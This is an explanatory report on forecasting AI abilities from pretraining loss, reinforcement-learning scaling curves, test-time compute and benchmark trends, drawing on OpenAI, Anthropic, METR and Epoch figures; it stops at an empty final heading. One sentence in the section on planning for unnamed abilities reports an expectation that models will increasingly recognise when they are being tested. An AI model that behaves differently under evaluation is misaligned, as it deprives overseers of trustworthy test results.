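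Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 to 0.1. The average loss falls by only 0.0003. Even the 0.2% margin of Marin's Delphi forecast is more than ten times as large. If a model learns thousands of such skills at different times, the small drops add up to a smooth curve. The drops become visible when there are few skills to learn. Baherwani and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial task with 16 separate rules. Its overall loss stayed level for long periods, then dropped when it learned another rule.

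A successful loss forecast is weak evidence that anyone can predict a particular ability, because the loss curve would look almost the same whether the model learned to write computer viruses at one level of loss or at a slightly lower one.

### OpenAI's loss levels

In the essay that OpenAI published in November 2026, Pachocki matched abilities to the company's losses on its own code:

| Loss | Ability |
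|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

The last row is a forecast, while the others describe what had already happened. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of advanced AI development, responded that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which level.

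Mathematics is the most instructive case because the sudden improvement surprised OpenAI's researchers even though they had been testing for it. They had been giving open problems to their models for more than a year. When they moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began solving them one after another.

This doesn't prove that mathematical skill itself jumped. A proof is an extreme case of an all-or-nothing answer, since one bad step can ruin it. If a proof needs 100 steps and a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37%, and at 99.9% in 90%. These figures are illustrative, since real models can notice and repair their mistakes, but they show how a steady gain in reliability could produce a sudden run of results. The essay gives no measurements of reliability on individual steps, which would show whether the skill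 jumped or improved steadily.

Lower loss also may not have caused the improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, accepts that the two were correlated but notes that many other things were improving at the same time. Models with losses close to GPT-4's have become far more capable through later training, so loss alone doesn't determine what the finished system can do. The table also has few rows, and Pachocki chose the abilities in it knowing what had happened.

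In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) object to this style of prediction. They argue that, unlike the claim that loss follows a power law, the claim that lower loss will bring new abilities can't be falsified if it doesn't specify which abilities will appear and when. They recommend that researchers register specific predictions in advance. Pachocki's forecast is somewhat better than the kind they criticise, because it names a range of loss. If several models reached 0.68 and showed no notable new abilities, that would count against the forecast. But nobody has said what would qualify as transformative, and a defender could always reply that testers had not yet found the new ability.

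### Planning for an unnamed ability

Such a forecast is enough to justify general preparations. A laboratory that expects to reach a loss of 0.70 can set aside time and staff for unusually broad testing before anyone relies on the model. Pachocki asks that, by the time such models first come into use, developers agree on how to evaluate them and have outsiders or internal critics attack the safety arguments for them. He also proposes shared limits on loss itself.

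The loss curve can help developers time these tests. As a large model trains, its loss falls through every value above its final one, and Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss and training data scored about the same regardless of size. A developer can therefore test checkpoints during the run instead of waiting for the end. This would not catch everything, since a skill can appear between two checkpoints and some abilities become visible only after further training.

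Knowing what to test is harder. The developers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any subject. Ganguli and colleagues cite this as an example of abilities that remain unknown until someone asks for them. Pachocki accepts that OpenAI may not be testing for the next abilities to appear. He also expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make the results less trustworthy at a time when testers have more abilities to look for.

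The forecast can't guide preparations that depend on which ability appears, such as a defense against automated hacking or an estimate of a new product's revenue. Those require choosing an ability and looking for early signs of it. One method is to give small models extra training on examples of the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) varied the number of examples and could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability, a much shorter range than forecasts of loss have reached.

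## Gains from reinforcement learning that loss does not show

Developers measure pretraining loss before a model goes through reinforcement learning, so even an exactly right forecast of that loss can miss much of what the finished model will be able to do. Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 give an idea of how much.

### Equal loss, different ability

The figures come from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws, in a reply to Pachocki's essay. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares models' pretraining losses with their scores on a capability index, a single number that combines many benchmark scores. The index is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles. A Chinese technology publication gives the numbers in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*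 (2026):

| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. For comparison, Anthropic's step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in 2026 raised the index by 4.7 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, yet it scored 12 points below o3. Loss still mattered, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and OpenAI trained neither model to reason at length before answering.

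Anthropic's newest models show index gains both with and without much change in loss. An unreleased model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and an index score of 175.8, while Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 with almost the same loss (0.237). Two later internal models had lower losses, 0.231 and 0.225, and scored 181.8 and 186.3.

The index is more reliable for comparing models within a laboratory than between the two, because Anthropic tested the Claude models in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. The scores also include the benefit of longer reasoning at the time of use, so the table can't show how much of o3's lead over GPT-4o came from training and how much from the extra computation o3 uses for each answer.

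In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes more broadly that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, must have come from training after pretraining and from reasoning models, because pretraining loss changed little over that period. However, OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published chart may not correct for that, which weakens the inference. The comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 avoids this problem because all three came after the change. Mowshowitz's conclusion also fits the timing in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which finds that the best index score began growing faster around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models.

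### Why laboratories' losses cannot be compared

Faisal (2026) writes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Claude's loss of 0.279 therefore doesn't mean that it predicted text three times as well as GPT-4o. The units alone could account for a gap of this size. If a token averages four characters, the same predictions give a loss of 0.9 per token or 0.225 per character.

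Microsoft has published one loss figure that is directly comparable with OpenAI's. According to thezvi, it tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test data, with permission, using the same tokenizer. The loss was 0.819, about the same as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested that laboratories might in future report bits per byte, which divides the loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens.

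That would solve the tokenizer problem but not the problem of training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability if they learned from different text. Pachocki similarly concedes in a footnote to the OpenAI essay that the loss of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on code is a poor guide to their general abilities because of what they trained on.

### How ability rises without lower loss

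Reinforcement learning trains a model to get a result, rather than to imitate human-written text as pretraining does. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model makes 16 attempts at each mathematical problem, and a program checks the final answers. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. If four attempts are right, the average reward is −0.5, so each right attempt is 1.5 above the average and each wrong one is 0.5 below it. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these differences.

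After many such updates, the model may solve the problem almost every time. It has learned to choose a method that works, which does not particularly help it predict the next token of a web page or code file. If all 16 attempts fail, however, their scores all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Longer reasoning also makes a model more capable. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation for a hard question and lets it build on earlier results. Pretraining loss does not measure this gain, because the model has to predict each token of an existing text without first writing out any steps. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what models can do without lowering their loss.

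Reinforcement learning began with a small compute budget. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) of it to train R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. They also report that reinforcement learning compute increased more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Starting from 3.75%, a developer can increase this compute about 27-fold before it equals pretraining compute. After that, another tenfold increase is as hard to fund as a tenfold increase in pretraining.

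### An S-shaped scaling law

Planning for this stage requires a curve of its own. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They set aside 1,000 problems from the training collection, measured the average pass rate on them every 100 training steps, and fitted the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises. M and B together describe efficiency, since they determine how quickly a run approaches its ceiling.

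When B is 1.7, close to its value for the team's largest run, a model has made 2% of its total gain at a tenth of M, 13% at a third of M, 87% at three times M and 98% at ten times M. Beyond that, more compute is nearly useless unless the developer can raise the ceiling.

The largest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. The team fitted curves to the first half of the run and extended them. The actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

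| Curve | Part of the run used (GPU-hours) | Predicted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped | 1,500 to 50,000 | 0.645 |
| S-shaped | 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.645 |
| Power law | 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.00 |
| Power law | 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 |

Three repeated runs at a smaller scale gave a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, the S-shaped curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours also predicted the pass rate up to 45,000 hours.

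These forecasts are good, but they are much easier to make than forecasts of pretraining loss. The extrapolation distance is between two and three, compared with 3,800 for Llama 3 and at least 10,000 for GPT-4. The predicted points also come from the same run as the fitted ones. If the midpoint M lay at 10,000 hours, the model would have made 94% of its gain by the halfway mark, leaving little to predict. A laboratory can use such a curve to decide whether to continue a run, or to compare two methods after a few thousand hours, but can't yet use it to predict what performance a model ten times as large would reach.

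The ceiling also depends on the recipe. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so the method that looks best in a short test may be the wrong choice for a long run. The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so a curve fitted to its early progress would have been useless for planning a longer run.

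The curve is also limited in what it can predict because the held-out problems resemble the training problems. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stagnated while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well S-shaped curves and straight lines predicted later parts of their own runs, and found that the reliability of these predictions varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test. Their models always improved at mathematics, which was part of the training. On many other tasks, when two models were trained on the same problems, one improved while the other got worse.

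An earlier paper, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), fitted a power law to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and accurately predicted how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the gains from extra size shrank as efficiency approached a limit.

### One law for both stages

A planner with a fixed budget has to divide it between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and neither of the separate curves gives the best split. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the question with chess, where both stages are cheap. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before moving. Finally they used reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward only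 if every move was right. Across 36 combinations of the two stages, they found the pattern

R = f(L) + g × (log C − log C₀)

where R is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, L the pretraining loss, C the compute for reinforcement learning and C₀ a fixed reference amount. The logarithms are to base 10, so g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. The straight line stands in for the rising middle part of an S-curve, because most of the runs were too short to reveal a ceiling.

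In this setting, pretraining helped in two ways. Models with lower loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99, and models pretrained on more tokens improved faster. But a model with higher loss can still finish ahead if its developer uses enough additional compute for reinforcement learning, which is probably roughly what happened with o3 and GPT-4.5.

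According to the fitted law, the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. Reinforcement learning that started from a weakly pretrained model gave little improvement for the compute used. The same relations between pretraining and reinforcement learning appeared in a check on one 1-billion-parameter language model, trained on mathematical text and saved at 14 points. This is encouraging, though the frontier models in Kaplan's table are far larger and have had much more varied training.

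### Compute at the time of use

A developer can also raise a finished model's performance by spending more compute on each question. The model can reason for longer, or it can make many attempts and keep one that passes a check. With N independent attempts and a success rate of p for each, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it within 100 attempts. Pass@N is the chance of solving a problem within N attempts, averaged over a benchmark. If the success rates of different problems were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share left unsolved after N attempts would be 1/(N + 1), or about 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. This is close to a power law, like the ones for loss. Problems with a success rate of zero would add a constant to the unsolved share, much like the irreducible loss.

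This helps only if the user can recognise a right answer. A program can run tests on code and a proof checker can verify a proof, but nobody can easily check 1,000 pieces of business advice.

Allowing more attempts per problem can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a base model solves every problem in 10% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves half of the problems in 80% of its attempts and never solves the rest. Its score on a single attempt rises from 10% to 40%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solves almost every problem and the trained model solves only half. Cheng and colleagues found a milder version of this reversal in most of their comparisons, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task called BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, one trained model improved from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. In the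 chess experiments, reinforcement learning barely changed how many puzzles the larger models solved within 16 attempts, and extra pretraining often improved that number more.

Longer reasoning also affects training. When Khatri and colleagues let their model write up to 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000, it improved more slowly at first but had a higher performance ceiling.

Unlike training compute, the compute for reasoning is used again for every answer. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ floating-point operations (FLOP) per token, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A billion such answers take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as Marin used to train its largest model.

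### Two readings of the later gains

In Pachocki's account, pretraining creates a model's abilities and later techniques draw them out. GPT-4 could already benefit from reasoning step by step, which led OpenAI to train for it. If this is right, the ability behind the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 was already latent in the base model, and pretraining limits what later training can achieve.

Kaplan accepts that loss helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but Faisal quotes him as calling it "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". On this view, large-scale reinforcement learning can add capabilities of its own. The equal-loss table is compatible both with this view and with the view that pretraining sets a limit, since o3 could have gained new abilities or made better use of old ones. The difference matters for planning because, if pretraining sets a limit,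 returns from later training will run out until the next base model arrives.

Some evidence favours Pachocki. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes one group of researchers who hold that the base model already contains every correct line of reasoning, because the model trained with reinforcement learning often solves no more problems than the base model when both get many attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that base models with more pretraining compute often scored lower than smaller ones, but the best scores after later training rose consistently with pretraining compute. One would expect this if pretraining creates potential that a base model's scores don't fully reveal.

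Other researchers have looked for problems that only the trained model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes giving the base and trained models the same large number of attempts and checking whether the trained model solves problems that the base model never did. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) did this with 256 attempts. During training, the model began to solve a fair number of problems that the base model had never solved, although it stopped solving others. But a model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts 46% of the time, so an unchanged model would also solve some of these problems if given another 256 attempts.

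Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of a trained model's answers used a method absent from 16 base-model answers to the same question. This finding has the same difficulty, because a method that the base model uses 3% of the time would be missing from 16 answers more often than not. The chess results avoid it because Shen and colleagues could calculate the probability of each move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of right moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a right move from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

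For long tasks, the distinction between latent and new abilities matters much less in practice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions it could not reach before. If a base model gets each of a task's 40 steps right half the time, it completes the task about once in a trillion attempts. That is too rare for anyone to get a full solution by sampling, even though the model can do each step.

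A better test of whether pretraining sets the limit would be to train one base model to its ceiling with several very different recipes. If it does, the ceilings should agree. Khatri and colleagues provide partial evidence. When they reversed individual choices in their final recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling stayed within the margin of error, while the larger Scout model had a much higher ceiling. Both results fit Pachocki's reading. But longer reasoning and larger batches raised the smaller model's ceiling, so the base model alone did not determine it.

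OpenAI could run the most informative experiment by giving the base models of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 the same reinforcement learning, in increasing amounts. If GPT-4.5 kept its lead, that would mean pretraining limits what later training can achieve. If the lead disappeared, that would favour Kaplan's view, provided the tests were hard enough to tell the two models apart.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, but 机器之心 reports that the capability index has not sped up as much. If Pachocki is right, the index should catch up as later training draws out what the new base models can do.

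## From compute to calendar dates

A scaling law has no term for time, so a planner who wants a date also has to forecast how fast training compute will grow and how fast methods will improve. The planner can't get either forecast from the small training runs used to fit the scaling law.

### Adding time to the formula

A run's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency relative to some older method. If a new method needs a third as much compute as the old one, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵. Suppose compute grows by a factor of g each year and efficiency by a factor of h. Effective compute then grows by g × h a year, and a target that needs M times today's effective compute is t years away:

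t = log M / (log g + log h)

From GPT-3 in 2020 to the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, training compute rose about 120-fold, or slightly more than threefold a year. The following example assumes that compute triples each year, that the target needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and that methods at first become twice as efficient each year. If the rate of efficiency growth doubles, methods become four times as efficient each year, because their efficiency doubles twice a year instead of once.

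| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Years to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2× | 3.9 |
| 3× | 4× | 2.8 |
| None | 2× | 10.0 |
| None | 4× | 5.0 |

Doubling efficiency growth brings the target forward by about a year. It halves the wait only if compute isn't growing at all.

The same quantities give the loss at a future date. If L₀ is today's loss, E the irreducible loss and k the compute exponent, then

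L(t) = E + (L₀ − E) × (g × h)^(−kt)

With the exponent of 0.178 from the refitted Chinchilla law, the reducible loss falls by 27% a year in the first row of the table and by 36% in the second. This assumes that a better method works just like extra compute and leaves E and k unchanged.

### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* plotted the pretraining losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, against their dates. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, at the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two joined straight lines to the series, leaving out an unreleased internal model. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR has since put the speed-up at roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet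 mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Such a wide range is unsurprising, because a line with one break has four adjustable values and the later segment covers less than a year.

The projected date depends heavily on the choice of slope. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from a model at 0.76, OpenAI would reach the middle of that range in about five months at the recent pace and in more than three years at the earlier one.

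Steady scaling can't produce a break this sharp. In the formula above, loss falls seven times as fast only if log(g × h) is at least seven times as large. A developer whose effective compute had been growing sixfold a year would need it to grow about 280,000-fold a year.

The early line probably understates what OpenAI could do. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, but the company kept releasing models with higher losses until the end of that year. It was getting its gains from reinforcement learning then, and smaller base models are cheaper to run. The chart therefore partly reflects which base models the company chose for its products. A straight line from GPT-4 to a loss of 0.76 in late 2026 falls by about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the early slope and a quarter of the later one.

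OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't separate the effect of research from that of compute. Forecasters need that separation because outsiders can partly observe the spending and construction that compute growth depends on, whereas research advances are much harder to extrapolate.

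### Doubts about the series

OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have made the early slope too shallow. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so a token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. If the chart doesn't correct for this, it understates the improvement between the two models. But the change can't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

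The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who doubts it. Because all the models predict the same text, much of the noise from the small sample affects them equally and cancels out in comparisons between them.

A change in training data is a more serious possibility. The test text is OpenAI's own code, and a model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily improving as much at other tasks. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) mentions the share of code in the training mixture as one of the unglamorous choices that can still bring gains. If OpenAI raised that share for its 2026 models, part of the acceleration would be specific to code.

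Even a perfectly measured fall in loss is hard to convert into progress, because nobody knows the irreducible loss of this text. Assuming the Chinchilla exponent applies, which is itself uncertain, a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would take about 6 times the effective compute with an irreducible loss of 0.4, and about 34 times with an irreducible loss of 0.6.

Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP in place of dates, which would be the most useful addition. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the older ones, larger runs would explain the acceleration. If they lay below it, better methods or different data would explain it. Losses per byte on several kinds of text would show whether the improvement was confined to code. The dates when pretraining finished would separate technical progress from decisions about what to release.

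According to Techkoll's report on METR's updated analysis, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That difference also makes it more likely that part of OpenAI's faster fall was a return to its earlier trend.

### Benchmark scores over the same period

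If lower loss brought proportionally greater ability, benchmark scores should have accelerated in 2026 as well. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relates a model's score on each benchmark to its ability with a formula of this kind:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger from weaker models. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known scores together, then scales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

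The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length, according to Epoch AI. An Epoch AI estimate from before 2026 put the acceleration at 90% and dated it to April 2024. The index therefore sped up while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026 the trend in loss broke instead, but METR finds no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index, Techkoll reports. The best ECI score rose by 7.4 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year, which is close to the earlier pace.

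The index would not show a small change over so short a time. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8 points, which spans more than five months of progress. An interval that wide could easily hide an acceleration of a few tens of per cent, but not a sevenfold one.

On December 5, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a research note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason for longer. Both indexes let models use those tokens freely, so scores can rise through better token use even when loss hardly changes. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from token use until 2025 and more from pretraining since.

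The large gains from GPT-4o to o3 at nearly equal loss support the first half of this account. The second half requires gains from token use to have slowed just as pretraining sped up, by about enough to keep the index on a straight line. A laboratory could have caused this by moving staff and compute from work on token use to pretraining, but the straight line could also be a coincidence of a few noisy points. If Pachocki's account is right, the index may not have caught up yet.

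### Which curve to extend

A forecaster who knows that progress has accelerated still has to choose which curve to use. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier part of a series, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

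Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted these measures best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. Such curves give nearly the same forecasts six months ahead but can differ by years over a decade.

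A single straight line fitted the fourth measure, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. Using the same slope to forecast legal or managerial work requires assuming that progress there has been equally fast.

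### Task length as a yardstick

METR's time horizon is an estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, where a task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled about every five months. An Epoch analysis from before 2026 found that growth on this measure accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

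The estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain, because METR can locate the halfway point only if its test contains enough tasks that a model fails. Its interval for Opus 4.6, which came out six months after GPT-5, runs from 5 to 66 hours. If we treat GPT-5's 3 hours as exact, the central estimate for Opus 4.6 implies that the horizon doubled every three months. The bottom of the interval implies a doubling every eight months, which would be a slowdown, and the top implies one about every six weeks.

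In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and the other durations are estimates.

Errors in those human times affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the human times treated as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every five months, that shift would move a predicted date by six months.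 The doubling time could also be biased if METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. Lee points out that real tasks depend on one another, involve other people and often have no agreed standard of success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with OpenAI's internal figures. It finds that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks AI completed with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months is a short period, and staff can give AI different tasks as they learn what it does well. But a planner who needs to know when AI will do a particular job should still give such records more weight than a benchmark.

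### Scales without a natural unit

Saying that progress has doubled assumes that equal distances on the scale are equal amounts of progress. Physics justifies that assumption for temperature, but no theory justifies it for AI ability. The ECI formula treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as the same step as a rise from 50% to 73%. A differently shaped S-curve might fit the scores about as well and give different distances. Researchers also keep designing new benchmarks to separate the best current models, so changes in the tests can affect the shape of the trend.

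Hours are a real unit, but they don't solve the problem. The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 was three times as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 when measured in hours, but less than a quarter as large when measured in doublings. Forecasters usually count doublings because the points then lie close to a straight line, which is easy to extrapolate. That doesn't show that every doubling is equally valuable or hard.

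Changing the measurement scale can't alter the order in which models reached a given level, or the date when one first passed a particular test. Forecasts of such events are therefore more reliable than statements about how many times faster AI is improving. A simultaneous bend in several differently built measures is also better evidence of a change in pace than a bend in one, although the ECI and the time horizon aren't fully independent because both draw heavily on programming tasks.

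### Faster progress at Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by METR, is the most detailed outside study of how quickly one laboratory is improving its models. METR had access to Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute and research records, and interviewed about 15 staff. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

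METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Compute may still have been growing, but it wasn't growing any faster than before. The formula for effective compute shows how much that demands of everything else. If compute had been growing threefold a year and efficiency twofold, their product was 6. Doubling the pace of progress means squaring that product, to 36. With compute still growing threefold, efficiency in the broadest sense, including gains from reinforcement learning, would have to grow twelvefold a year. (This treats the index as rising in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute.)

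Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and a main contributor to the 2020 scaling laws paper, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. The largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, used 3.8 × 10²⁵. Extending the threefold yearly growth from there would have given about 3.4 × 10²⁶ by mid-2026, more than three times what most Claude models used. Yet the Claude models that Epoch lists from the first seven months of 2026 score between 152 and 162 on the ECI, against 129 for that Llama model, so a forecast based only on compute would have badly underestimated them.

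METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. In surveys and interviews, staff reported large benefits, mainly from AI that assisted them rather than AI working alone. METR notes that such reports are hard to interpret. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check the acceleration much better than its cause.

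A simpler explanation is that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, in which case AI assistance need not have played much part. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in an autumn 2026 post in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that the 2024 acceleration in the ECI was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year, but they did in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two.

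The shape of the increase is also uncertain. On METR's chart, Anthropic's index now rises by about 29 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) re-examined the chart and found that a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the points well.

These explanations imply quite different dates. If reinforcement learning arrived late, Anthropic's progress should settle at its new pace and may slow as that training reaches its limit. If AI is speeding up research, better models should speed it up further, and progress should keep accelerating, both at Anthropic and at other laboratories. A year of data from several companies would help distinguish the two explanations. For now, METR's access to internal records is a good reason to take the second seriously, but the public evidence doesn't rule out the first.

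### How fast methods improve

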